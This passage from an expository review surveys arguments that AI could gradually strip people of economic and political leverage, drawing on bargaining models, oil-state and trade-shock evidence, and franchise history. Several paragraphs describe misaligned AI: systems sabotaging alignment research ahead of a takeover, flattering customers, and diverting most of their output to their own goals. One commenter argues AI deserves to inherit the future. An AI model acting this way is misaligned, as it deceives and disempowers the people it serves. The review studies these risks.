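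By default, that economy's waste and use of resources would endanger people. It might still support them, but not because they produced anything. Many people would have created the companies for separate reasons, so no one would be responsible for the safety of the whole economy. Critch and Krueger were listing dangers for researchers to work on and did not estimate how likely this one was. Krueger later co-authored the gradual disempowerment paper.

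Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to work out how long trade could protect people. People and AI systems divide one unit of resources, of which people receive a share x. Let θ be the fraction of their full productivity that the AI systems would keep without human help. If they give people enough to secure that help, they produce in proportion to 1 − x. If they give people nothing, they have all the resources but produce only in proportion to θ. AI systems that care nothing about people will therefore share resources only if

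x < 1 − θ

Let xₕ be the share of resources people need to live as well as they did before AI, and let θ be the fraction of full productivity that the AI systems can reach on their own. Trade can protect people only as long as xₕ is less than 1 − θ. For example, if AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need only a quarter as many, so trade can protect them until θ reaches 75 percent. The AI systems' total output cancels out of the condition, so a very powerful AI that depends on people can be a better trading partner for them than a weaker one that doesn't.

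People might get less than this maximum. In a bargain, each side can count only on what it would have if talks failed. For people, that could be less than they had before AI, because AI systems could outbid them for land and energy. People could improve their position if they could inflict losses on the AI systems, but those losses would have to grow along with the AI economy.

The supplier of something essential has leverage only if the buyer can't get it elsewhere. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups of people can each provide what the AI systems need, the groups undercut one another until none gains from the trade. A small group that controls the supply of computer chips could therefore do well for a long time while everyone else lost out.

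Mohseni assumes that AI will depend less on people as it improves. If people kept finding new tasks that they did better than AI, as Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, trade could keep protecting them. The model also treats AI systems as having their own goals. If the systems remain tools, everyone else is bargaining with the people who control them.

### Jobs without leverage

People could lose their leverage without losing their jobs. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, supposes that Imas is right and displaced workers find plenty of work in services where customers want a human, such as fitness training, therapy and craft brewing. Truck drivers can halt an economy by striking, but a strike by personal trainers would stop nothing essential, so the trainers could be well paid and still have no way to pressure those in power.

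Borretti argues that a group has political power if it can coordinate and can either fight or withhold work that others depend on. Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were scattered and illiterate, so they could not organize. Soviet citizens could read and did essential work, but surveillance and censorship kept them from organizing. After AI takes over essential work, people might be able to communicate freely but have no essential work to withhold. AI could also make them easier to watch, and armed drones could defeat them if they rebelled.

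Imas's list of human services also includes nursing and childcare, where strikes cause disruption. But a childcare strike puts pressure on employers mainly because parents miss work, so it would hardly affect an employer that uses AI instead of human workers.

Restrepo predicts a similar mix of jobs, since in his model AI does all the work that growth requires and people keep only some of the work that growth doesn't require. But if Jones and Tonetti are right that AI will long be unable to do some essential tasks, the electricians and carers who do those tasks could halt the economy by striking, and would have more leverage than most workers do now. People's influence may therefore depend more on the kind of work that remains than on the number of jobs.

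Borretti raises a good objection to his own argument. If service jobs give people little power, countries should have become more authoritarian as workers moved from factories to offices, but they did not. He replies that services make up about 80 percent of the French economy, yet workers in the other 20 percent can still paralyze the country, and office workers benefit from the leverage of truck drivers and dockers. He dislikes this reply because it is hard to disprove, since democracies could look healthy until AI takes over the last essential jobs.

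He also considers several ways the danger might never materialize. He thinks the most likely is inertia. Retired people are powerful in Western countries although they don't work, and the people who do have jobs and weapons prefer stability to chaos. Another is that AI might stay much better at some kinds of thinking than at others, which would keep people useful. The history of voting rights is a more direct test of whether people can keep political influence once the state no longer needs their work.

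### Would everyone lose, or only most people?

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the argument convincing only if power becomes concentrated in a few people's hands or AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers or users did not intend.

Davidson accepts that governments and companies might neglect citizens whose work they no longer needed, even if nobody planned it. But he doubts that the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose power too. If their AI systems were honest and obedient, the systems would warn them, and only a few dozen people would have to agree on a solution. In what he calls very rough notes, he guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

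He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Companies could have millions of AI systems research the problem. If those systems were reasonably well aligned, they would probably solve it, and if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

Davidson then tried to build the strongest version of the case he was criticizing. In this version, about 20 AI companies and several rival powers compete, and customers prefer AI systems that flatter them to ones that tell them unwelcome truths. Anyone who wants to keep up has to use AI that diverts more than 99 percent of what it produces to its own purposes. Governments cannot agree to stop, because each would have to let a rival's AI inspect its systems. Davidson found this more persuasive than he had expected, but still unlikely.

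In the discussion of Davidson's post, Kulveit mainly argues that calling an AI "aligned" doesn't specify whom it serves. Suppose an AI runs a government's daily business. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions that the AI makes. If it obeys the president personally, the country has moved from a republic toward a dictatorship. Kulveit also doubts that people with formal power will keep real power. For example, much in Britain is still done in the king's name, although he decides little of it. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their powers largely through rebellion and the threat of it, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual drift.

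Krueger argues that the theory's dependence on misalignment is hardly a weakness, because current AI systems are already misaligned to some extent. He also thinks leaders might knowingly give up control, for example by accepting a hundred years of wealth and power after which their AI takes over. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and there may be no obviously fair way to do that.

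In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud calls honest AI advisers the biggest reason for hope. But people can all see a war coming and still fail to prevent it. He also suspects that governments would not let citizens have AI that was good at organizing anti-government protests. He expects people to gradually lose touch with their governments and then lose power quickly, for instance in a coup.

That forecast is close to Davidson's own worry about concentrated power. Krueger's first reply is also a partial concession, because it makes misalignment part of the explanation. Kulveit's point about whom AI serves is the strongest answer, since it applies even to AI that does exactly what an institution wants. But none of the three describes in detail how well-informed leaders would lose control, which is what Davidson asked for. Most people would lose their influence whether or not leaders kept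 control, so the two outcomes might feel much the same to them.

### Can capital replace wages?

Davidson's economic objection is that wages are only one kind of income. If AI does all the work and nobody pays it, all income goes to the owners of capital, such as land, data centers and company shares. Those owners are people, and AI could invest their money at least as well as any human adviser. If AI systems did earn wages, he argues, competition among cheap copies might keep wages low, or governments could tax away more than half of them. Humanity as a whole would keep its wealth, but a small fraction of people would own most of it.

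*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2024) compares humanity's position to that of Europe's landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years, they lost their dominance to people who owned factories, railways and mines, sometimes without violence.

According to Millidge, the most valuable capital in an AI economy may be something today's owners don't have. They could try to buy a share of everything through index funds, but these mostly hold established companies, and much of the growth in an economic revolution goes to new ones. Some successful new companies need so little investment that outsiders never get a chance to buy shares.

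Small losses also add up. If human owners lost 1 percent of their share of the world's capital to AI systems in every round of investment, they would hold about half of their original share after 69 rounds. If they lost half their share each time, they would hold less than 1 percent of it after seven. Millidge thinks that established owners have usually received less than half of the value created and that faster growth makes the rounds shorter.

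This calculation assumes that none of the AI systems' share returns to people. If people lost 1 percent of their share in each round, but taxes returned 1 percent of the AI systems' share to them, the human share would settle at one half instead of shrinking toward zero. But people would then depend on governments to keep collecting the tax.

The calculation also requires AI systems to own things, legally or in practice. Davidson sees no competitive reason for that, because a person can let an AI run a business without supervision and still own the profits. On LessWrong, an online forum, a commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* made a related argument. The commenter said that the aristocrats lost ground to industrialists who worked for themselves, and would have kept their share if the industrialists had worked faithfully for them, as aligned AI would for its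 owners.

Commenters there also disagreed about what happened to the aristocrats. Some pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the surviving families, and that far fewer people live on inherited land today than in the eighteenth century. Even if the heirs did stay rich, they lost most of their power, which is relative disempowerment. Millidge accepts that people could live in great abundance while their share of the economy shrank toward zero.

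People can also own a company without controlling it. Someone who holds shares in hundreds of companies through a pension fund has almost no say in what any of them does. Millidge expects owners to have even less control when AI managers know more and act faster than the owners do, so people could lose control of companies long before they lost ownership. In the discussion of Davidson's post, Kulveit made a similar point about income with the example of Britain's tax authority, which collects money in the king's name although he has hardly any say in how much it collects or how the money is spent.

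The objection from capital is weakest for people who own little or none. Duvenaud noted in his reply to Davidson that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on Philip Trammell's blog, describes returns that went to investors like the sultan of Oman but not to ordinary American savers. It concludes that unless the rich become far more generous, essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality would be a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital. But another commenter pointed out to Duvenaud that these barriers to investing also exclude most AI systems, so they would mainly benefit a few people with the right access.

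If people lived on capital and couldn't go back to work, a confiscation or a crash would also do them more harm. Davidson asked why people would depend on the state any more than they do now, since property already relies on it completely. Duvenaud answered that someone who loses her savings but can still work won't starve, while a pensioner who loses her pension might. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (Kulveit, 2026) adds that a property right is often just an entry in a database run by a state or a company, and has value only while someone with power enforces it.

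Davidson suggests that governments could use taxes on AI to give everyone capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. At a 4 percent return, $1 million would provide $40,000 a year. This would protect people better than a yearly payment, which a government could end by not renewing the budget, but it would not protect them from a government willing to seize their capital.

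*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts nearly the opposite of what Millidge does. It argues that AI will make those who already have power more effective and harder to displace, and will reduce society's reasons to care about everyone else. The two essays disagree about whether today's owners would keep their position, but people who depend on wages do badly in both.

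### Which premises remain in dispute?

Few people in this debate deny that governments and companies depend on human work today, but there is more disagreement about whether AI could end that dependence. Many economists expect comparative advantage to keep people employed, because even a superior worker gains by leaving some tasks to others. Kulveit replies that this works because a person who does one job can't do another at the same time. A company that can run another copy of an AI system has no such limit, so it will pay a person no more than the copy costs. Kulveit thinks that could be one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, or 0.15 cents an hour if the minimum wage is $15. At that wage, few employers would bother to hire anyone. The argument fails if computing power stays scarce or if AI still can't do some essential tasks.

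Researchers also disagree about how far competition would push companies and governments. Davidson thinks a handful of governments could regulate a handful of AI companies, while Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that hold back to fall behind those that don't. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI advances without interruption while people lose influence. A war, a financial crash or a public backlash could slow AI development and give people time to respond.

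It is also unclear why a loss in one system should spread to the others. Davidson asks why the economy, the state and culture would not help keep one another healthy, since all three start in reasonable condition. Kulveit and colleagues show that influence can spread harm from one system to another, but not that it usually does. In their tobacco example, many governments eventually restricted smoking and advertising, although voters then still had the leverage that AI might take away.

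AI systems that don't need people would also not necessarily harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if AI systems could get everything they wanted without taking what people have, and accepts that growth could make people very cheap to support. But an AI with unlimited goals would have a use for all land and energy, and the low cost of supporting people would not by itself give it a reason to do so.

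Some critics reject the assumption that losing control must be bad. Davidson argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could bring them more of what they want. One LessWrong commenter goes further and compares AI systems to children who deserve to inherit the future. This disagreement is about whose interests should count, so better evidence about labor markets could not settle it.

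## Do groups that lose economic importance lose political influence?

People seldom lose political rights just because they matter less to the economy. But people without such rights find it harder to win them from a government that doesn't need their work or taxes. The main evidence for this comes from oil states, and political scientists disagree about how strong it is. In the regions hit by Chinese imports, voters kept enough influence to change elections and trade policy, but they did not get their jobs back.

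### Governments that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues use the rentier state as an example of a government that depends less on its citizens. Rent here means income from owning something scarce, such as an oil field. The economist Hossein Mahdavy described rentier states in a 1970 essay on Iran, and Beblawi and Luciani (1987) edited an influential book on the idea.

In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987) calls a country a rentier state if its economy relies mainly on rent from abroad, the government receives most of that rent, and only a few people help to produce it. The Arab oil states of the 1980s fitted this definition closely. Oil provided more than 90 percent of their government revenue, and the oil industry employed 2 to 3 percent of their workers.

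Most governments must collect money before they can spend it, but a rentier government's main task is to hand it out. In the early 1950s, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait began buying land from prominent families at prices largely unrelated to its market value. Gulf governments also gave jobs to most citizens who wanted them and provided schools and health care free or very cheaply. They collected almost no taxes, and Beblawi argues that citizens therefore demanded much less say in politics.

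Beblawi counts only rent from abroad when defining a rentier state, because a government funded by a domestic industry still needs that industry to be productive, which has so far meant needing its workers. If AI companies employed hardly anyone, a government funded by them could resemble a rentier state even though its revenue was domestic.

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) draws the same parallel and proposes that governments tax the use of AI models while they still have reasons to look after citizens. But a government funded mainly by this tax would depend on AI much as Kuwait's depends on oil, so the tax would protect citizens only if they could still decide how the money was spent.

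### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared countries that exported different amounts of oil, adjusting for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. He estimated that a country as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria would lose about 1.5 points on a 10-point democracy scale.

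Oil money could have this effect in several ways. A government can use it to keep taxes low and buy support, or to pay for stronger police and armed forces. An oil economy can also grow without the social changes, such as more schooling, that have often led people to demand democracy.

Ross found no such harm from exports of food and other farm products, which employ many more people. He also found that governments that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic. Adjusting for taxation reduced oil's estimated effect by 17 percent, so it seems to explain only a small part of that effect.

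Oil countries might have been less democratic for reasons unrelated to oil. One way to check is to compare each country only with itself at other times. When Ross did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect, as he reports in a footnote.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) built *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* around this objection. They followed countries over much longer periods, some from 1800, and found that governments did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. In many tests, resources even seemed to help democracy.

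Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of this period provides little evidence about rentier states. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalized the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Andersen and Ross found that oil producers became democratic about as often as other countries from 1940 to 1980, but less than half as often after 1980.

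They also criticize Haber and Menaldo for looking at resource-rich countries without a comparison group. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil did so faster.

This reply is convincing about timing, but the estimated effect is not very large. Among oil producers since the mid-1980s, oil income explains about 3 percent of the variation in democracy scores. Andersen and Ross think their method understates the effect because it includes democracies, which oil does not seem to harm.

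Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, found the same difference in data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Resource dependence made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived.

Other researchers doubt that oil income generally hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on several measures of democracy. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that any harm is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic, as did Indonesia. Smith and Waldner see survivorship bias in the data, since the small Gulf monarchies may exist as separate states only because of unusual historical circumstances. When they corrected for this bias, they found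 no evidence of a resource curse.

The strongest recent evidence for the theory comes from countries whose oil was running out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries before and after their oil production peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores were about 9 percentage points above the general trend among these countries.

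In the countries with revenue data, government revenue fell by about 10 percentage points of GDP in the first ten years. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive, as one would expect if rulers no longer had enough money to ignore their citizens or buy their support. Other events around the time of the peaks could explain these changes, but democracy had not been rising unusually fast in these countries beforehand. Even so, they remained much less democratic than countries without oil. We also could not expect a government's income from AI to run out as an oil field does.

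### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

Norway is the usual counterexample to the rentier theory. *Resolving the automation paradox*, a 2026 paper on labor's share of income, notes that Norway is a democracy and invests its oil profits in a public fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. But Norway adopted universal suffrage in 1913, so voters could already decide who would control the money when the country made its first major oil discovery in 1969.

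Norway also never depended on oil as heavily as the Gulf states did. According to Ross, fuel exports equaled about 13 percent of Norway's GDP in 1995, compared with 46 percent of Kuwait's. Most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a large windfall, but not what would happen to one that no longer needed its people's work.

The Gulf monarchies come closer to that situation. Their rulers shared the oil wealth widely, partly to gain the loyalty of important families. Gulf citizens live well but have little say in government, which is an example of relative disempowerment.

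Foreign workers in the Gulf complicate the theory because they show that an economy can depend on a group's labor without giving its members any leverage. They do most of the private-sector work, but an employer can replace one foreign worker with another, and the government can deport anyone who protests. They have fewer rights than citizens, even though the economy needs citizens' work less. Beblawi describes how foreigners in many trades had to work under the name of a citizen, who took a share of their earnings.

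Kuwait is a partial exception among the monarchies. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) pointed out that Kuwait had lively parliamentary elections with 70 percent turnout, although oil provided over 90 percent of government income. But the emir could still overrule the voters. In May 2024, the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

### How voters responded to Chinese imports

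The regions that lost factories to Chinese competition offer a different test because their residents already had the vote. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) compared American areas with more and less exposure to Chinese imports in *Importing Political Polarization?*. Between 2002 and 2010, an area at the 75th percentile of exposure became about 15 percentage points more likely than one at the 25th to elect a conservative Republican to Congress. Most of these gains came at the expense of moderate Democrats.

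Among the areas that lost factory work, those with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where most residents belonged to minorities became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Voter turnout rose, and both liberal and conservative donors gave more money, so the loss does not seem to have made people there withdraw from politics.

The effect on presidential elections was small but could have decided one. Between 2000 and 2016, the Republican share of the vote rose about 1 percentage point more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports than in one at the 25th. The estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. In a related note, Autor and colleagues calculate that if the rise in Chinese imports had been half as large, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016,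 and therefore the presidency. The calculation assumes that the imports affected the election only through each area's Republican vote share.

In Europe, Chinese imports also helped parties that opposed open trade. *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018) studied elections in 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. It used Chinese exports to the United States as an instrument to isolate the import growth that originated in China. It found that regions more exposed to Chinese imports shifted to the right and gave more support to nationalist and radical-right parties. These parties typically combined free-market policies at home with protection from foreign competition. In another study, which Autor and colleagues cite, Colantone and Stanig found that British regions more exposed to Chinese trade voted more strongly to leave the European Union.

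These voters kept their political influence and may even have gained some. According to Autor and colleagues, Feigenbaum and Hall found that members of Congress from exposed districts became more likely to vote for protectionist bills, especially where elections were close. The United States raised tariffs in 2018 and 2019. Autor and colleagues report that voters in the communities the tariffs protected became more likely to support Donald Trump in 2020, although the promised factory jobs had not appeared.

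People can therefore influence a government without getting what they need from it. Politicians had good reason to seek these voters' support, but could win it with a policy that failed to bring back the voters' jobs.

This is still a mild test of the disempowerment argument. Most adults in the exposed regions had jobs, and the researchers measured votes by place, so they cannot tell how much of the change came from people who had lost work. The government also still needed American workers in general, even if it needed fewer furniture makers.

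### Taxes, soldiers and riots

If people keep their influence mainly because they can vote, it matters how they got the vote. Kulveit and colleagues rely partly on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that war forced European rulers to bargain with their subjects, who could demand something in return for soldiers and money. Britain, for example, introduced conscription in 1916 and gave the vote to almost all adult men and many women over 30 in 1918.

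Rulers have often taken taxes and soldiers from people without granting them rights. Prussia had universal conscription from 1814, yet until 1918 its elections gave much more weight to the votes of rich taxpayers. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy. Women in New Zealand, however, won the vote in 1893 although the state did not need them as soldiers. A government's need for people gives them something to bargain with, but they also have to be able to organize and refuse to cooperate.

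Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put more weight on the fear of revolution. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they argue that rich elites share power instead of just giving the poor money because the poor have no reason to trust a promise of future payments. The elite can break that promise once the threat of revolution has passed. Giving poor people the vote makes it more credible, since they can then help decide future taxes and spending.

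Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested this explanation in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). In 1830 and 1831, English farm laborers rioted over low pay and smashed the threshing machines that were taking away their winter work. These "Swing riots" happened between two parliamentary elections. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each English constituency and found that politicians who favored wider voting rights won more seats where there had been more riots. The new parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832.

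In this case, people who were losing their work to machines helped make the government more democratic. They could do so because unemployed people can still be numerous and angry enough to riot. But the rioters themselves gained little. The authorities hanged 19 of them and sent around 500 to Australia, and the 1832 act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men. Most farm laborers did not get the vote until 1884.

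Fear of revolt also gives people influence only while suppressing a revolt is difficult or might fail. AI-controlled weapons could therefore remove this influence, even though it never depended on people's jobs.

### Pensioners

Retired people are the clearest example of a large group that has political influence without working. According to the US Census Bureau, 76 percent of American citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in 2020, compared with 51 percent of those aged 18 to 24. Since 2011, British governments have normally raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5 percent.

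Public pensions may have created some of this influence. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell argues that Social Security helped turn older Americans from a relatively inactive group into one of the most active. The program gave them more money and time for politics, and a benefit to defend. When the Reagan administration proposed cutting benefits for early retirees in 1981, the Senate voted 96 to 0 against the idea.

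Pensioners have organized to defend their government payments, which is evidence against the claim that people who live on such payments must become politically weak. If governments paid everyone an income because AI had taken their jobs, the recipients might organize to defend it too.

But pensioners have advantages that such recipients might lack. They earned their pensions through earlier work, and most workers expect to retire one day, so they have a reason to protect pensions too. Many pensioners also have working children who would otherwise have to support them. Even so, pensioners' influence is limited when a government runs out of money. Greece repeatedly cut pensions during its debt crisis after 2010 to meet its foreign creditors' conditions.

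### When cotton planters no longer needed workers

Governments and employers who need people's labor may also have a reason to keep them powerless. In the American South, cotton planters needed large numbers of cheap workers, many of them Black, who had few other choices. In *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (1999), Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie describe how planters offered loyal workers housing, credit and protection from the police or hostile neighbors. In return, the workers stayed and accepted low pay.

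Federal benefits threatened this arrangement because workers with another source of support would have depended less on the planter. Southern members of Congress used their great power over legislation to keep such benefits from farmworkers. For example, the Social Security Act of 1935 excluded them.

Machines picked only a small part of the South's cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by about 1970. Alston and Ferrie argue that planters, needing fewer workers, had less reason to keep them dependent, so Southern politicians became less determined to block federal welfare programs. The government greatly expanded these programs in the 1960s.

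Mechanization was only one of the causes. The civil rights movement forced Congress to protect Black Southerners' right to vote in 1965. Millions of them had already moved to northern and western cities, where they could vote, politicians wanted their support, and many found factory work. The cotton picker made it less profitable to oppress farmworkers but gave them no power, which they gained largely by organizing and by moving to places where employers still wanted their labor.

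### How strong is the link?

The evidence suggests a moderate link between a group's economic importance and its political influence in autocracies, and a weaker one in established democracies. Rulers who can fund their governments with oil seem to stay in power longer, at least since the 1970s, but voters in oil-rich Norway and retired people in many countries have kept their influence. A fall in demand for labor does not always leave workers with less freedom, because the powerful have also had a reason to control people whose labor they needed.

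In all these cases, however, someone still needed other people's labor. Gulf rulers relied on foreign workers and on human soldiers and police. American factory towns belonged to a country that depended on its citizens' work and taxes, and pensioners lived partly on what younger workers produced.

The groups that kept their influence may have been protected by laws and elections, which might still protect people if AI did most of the work. Or they may have benefited from the leverage of others who still had jobs. The historical cases cannot separate these explanations, because no society has yet been able to do without most of its people's work.

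## What would make the loss of economic leverage irreversible, and what would keep it reversible?

The loss of economic leverage would become irreversible if people also lost every means of winning it back, such as free elections, property and the skills to run essential services themselves. In the past, displaced workers who recovered usually did so because some employer still needed people. If AI did nearly all work, including new kinds of work, recovery would depend on what people had secured while employers and governments still needed them.

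### Would the old routes to recovery stay open?

Displaced workers have often moved to other work. American shoemakers, for example, became farmers, laborers and factory hands. If AI could do those jobs too, displaced workers would have to compete with it in every occupation they tried, and with everyone else it had displaced. They could still move to other work if, as Jones and Tonetti expect, some essential tasks remain too hard for AI.

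New industries have also replaced lost jobs, but they help only if the new jobs last. If new industries create 3 million jobs a year and each job lasts 30 years before AI takes it over, they will eventually employ 90 million people at a time. If each job lasts two years, they will never employ more than 6 million.

*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) presents a model in which a crisis becomes more likely when companies adopt AI faster than new fields of work appear. In this model, AI's capabilities matter less than how companies actually use it, which also depends on profits and on how easily they can reorganize. Slow adoption could therefore let workers keep moving into new fields for a while, even if AI were technically able to do most jobs.

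When a trade disappeared, young people often did better than the workers who had spent years in it, because they could train for something else. That would help them little if AI could do whatever they trained for. The pace of job loss also matters. A working life lasts about 40 years, so roughly 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, and an occupation can shrink at that rate without layoffs. If AI took over 10 percent of all jobs every year, retirements would cover only a quarter of the loss, and young people would find hardly any vacancies.

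American factory towns also received tax money from places that were doing better. If AI displaced most workers everywhere, that money would have to come from the owners of capital.

However, people might do better politically if they lost their jobs at the same time. At most about a third of Americans lived in places that Chinese imports left worse off, so the rest of the country could outvote them. If most voters lost their jobs within a few years, they could outvote the owners. Slower automation could keep them divided. If AI displaced a tenth of all workers every three years, the displaced would be a minority for the first 15 years, and by the time they were a majority, far fewer people would still have jobs and be able to strike.

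Displaced workers recovered in economies that still needed people, so the recovery rates in displacement studies don't carry over to humanity as a whole. The evidence on how slowly people adjust is more relevant, because it makes a fast transition look more dangerous. But displaced workers had almost no say over the machines or imports that displaced them, whereas humanity could slow AI down or tax it if enough governments agreed.

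### Can automation pay for itself?

Workers also have some leverage as savers. They put part of their wages into bank deposits and pension funds, which help pay for new factories and data centers. A company that replaces its staff with AI therefore reduces the savings that could finance more automation.

Edhan and Hellman ask when automation could continue without workers' savings, a point they call automation breakaway. Let Yₖ be the income from physical capital such as buildings and machines, and Yₐ the income from AI systems that do people's work. Owners save a fraction sₖ of the first and sₐ of the second. If I is the investment it takes to maintain and extend automation, breakaway requires

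sₖYₖ + sₐYₐ ≥ I

Suppose automation needs investment of 20 a year and owners save 40 percent of all non-labor income. When that income is 40, owners save 16, and the other 4 must come from workers' savings. Once it reaches 50, owners save the full 20 and no longer need workers' savings.

An economy could pass this threshold and later fall back below it. If the next stage of automation needed investment of 30, non-labor income would have to reach 75. For breakaway to last, each advance in automation must therefore generate enough extra saving to cover its extra cost.

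Owners can become able to finance automation without workers' savings even if automation makes the economy smaller. Suppose total income falls from 100 to 95, with owners' income rising from 40 to 60 and workers' income falling from 60 to 35. Owners can now finance automation by themselves. Edhan and Hellman also show that investors may start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still worth using, because they expect wages to shrink later.

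A government could still tax the owners after breakaway, so breakaway alone would not make people's loss of influence irreversible. If owners had non-labor income of 60, a tax of 25 percent would leave them with 45, of which they would save 18, too little to finance automation on their own. If their non-labor income rose to 80, the tax would have to exceed 37.5 percent to keep their savings too low. Breakaway therefore makes it harder for voters to stop automation by taxing owners.

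The formula also doesn't specify who the owners are. If every citizen held an equal share of the AI systems, the people who no longer earned wages would finance automation. Companies could also still need human workers for some tasks even after they no longer needed workers' savings, so strikes could still work.

In the simplest version of the model, Edhan and Hellman assume, rather than derive, that nobody can undo automation once companies have introduced it. Savings have been a weak form of leverage. Pension funds mostly invest where they expect a good return, and savers rarely organize to withhold their money the way strikers withhold their work.

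*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form of company for AI agents and considers the objection that such companies would speed up gradual disempowerment. It answers in part that protection against many kinds of disempowerment has to be political. This is reasonable as long as people still control their governments when they need that protection.

### Will people act while they still can?

Workers can win concessions by striking or threatening revolt, but they need institutions to make those gains last, as Acemoglu and Robinson argued about the vote. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of how capitalism survives its crises, argues that such institutions include payments that rise automatically in a slump and constitutional rights to benefits.

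*Crisis without Collapse* cites Aidt and Jensen's finding that European countries were more likely to extend the vote between 1820 and 1938 when revolution seemed more likely. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party competing with him for workers' support. Even voting rights and social insurance last only if people keep defending them.

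If people saw early that AI would replace them, they could use their votes and strikes to obtain a share of the wealth AI produces and strong legal protection for that share. They would then already have other sources of influence when they lost their jobs, much as Norwegians already had the vote when they found oil. If people saw it late, they would have to ask for the same things when their strikes no longer did any economic damage.

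People might be slow to notice that they are losing economic leverage. If wages rise before they collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's model, most workers will have little cause for alarm until late in the process. So far, AI seems to have harmed mainly young people whom employers never hired, and they have no job to strike from. Truck drivers and dockers, whose strikes do the most damage, might keep their jobs longer than office workers and have little reason to risk their pay by striking in support of them.

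On the other hand, politicians have started to respond unusually early. By 2026, Americans were proposing AI taxes and new benefits, and China had issued guidelines on AI and employment, although AI had not yet visibly reduced total employment in the United States.

People would probably not lose all their means of influence at the same time, and some would be easier to regain than others.

| Means of influence | How people could lose it | What it would take to regain it |
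|---|---|---|
| Strikes | AI can replace strikers at short notice | Employers need people again |
| Ownership | People without wages sell what they own, or a government seizes it | A government redistributes property |
| Skills | People stop practicing and training others | Years of training, and teachers who still know the work |
| Votes | Rulers abolish free elections, or elected officials can't control the AI systems that carry out their decisions | Rulers give way, or people force them to |

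People may keep the vote longer than their other sources of leverage, because a government would have to abolish elections openly. While their votes still counted, people could recover property through taxes and skills through public training. If they lost free elections after losing the power to strike, they would have few peaceful ways to recover anything.

The loss of skills is harder to notice. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to manage without AI. Officials keep moving experts and money from long-term work to the latest crisis, and they use human judgment less because it looks slow and expensive beside AI. Eventually too few capable people are left to challenge the AI's decisions. Rebuilding that expertise would take years of spending, and something else would always seem more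 urgent.

In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Common safeguards, such as a formal way to contest AI decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it, because they rely on the expertise that is disappearing. These dates are not forecasts, because they depend on Sahoo's assumptions, including that a point of no return exists.

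Countries have recovered lost skills, though at a high cost. Britain completed a nuclear power station in 1995 and didn't start building the next one until the late 2010s, when it relied on a French company to lead the work. If people everywhere stopped learning a skill, no country would have foreign experts to call in, although people might be able to relearn it from AI.

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step toward permanent disempowerment is not evidence for the next. A government that used AI for most of its decisions could still turn back if it had trained staff and courts that could overrule the AI.

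### Taxing AI

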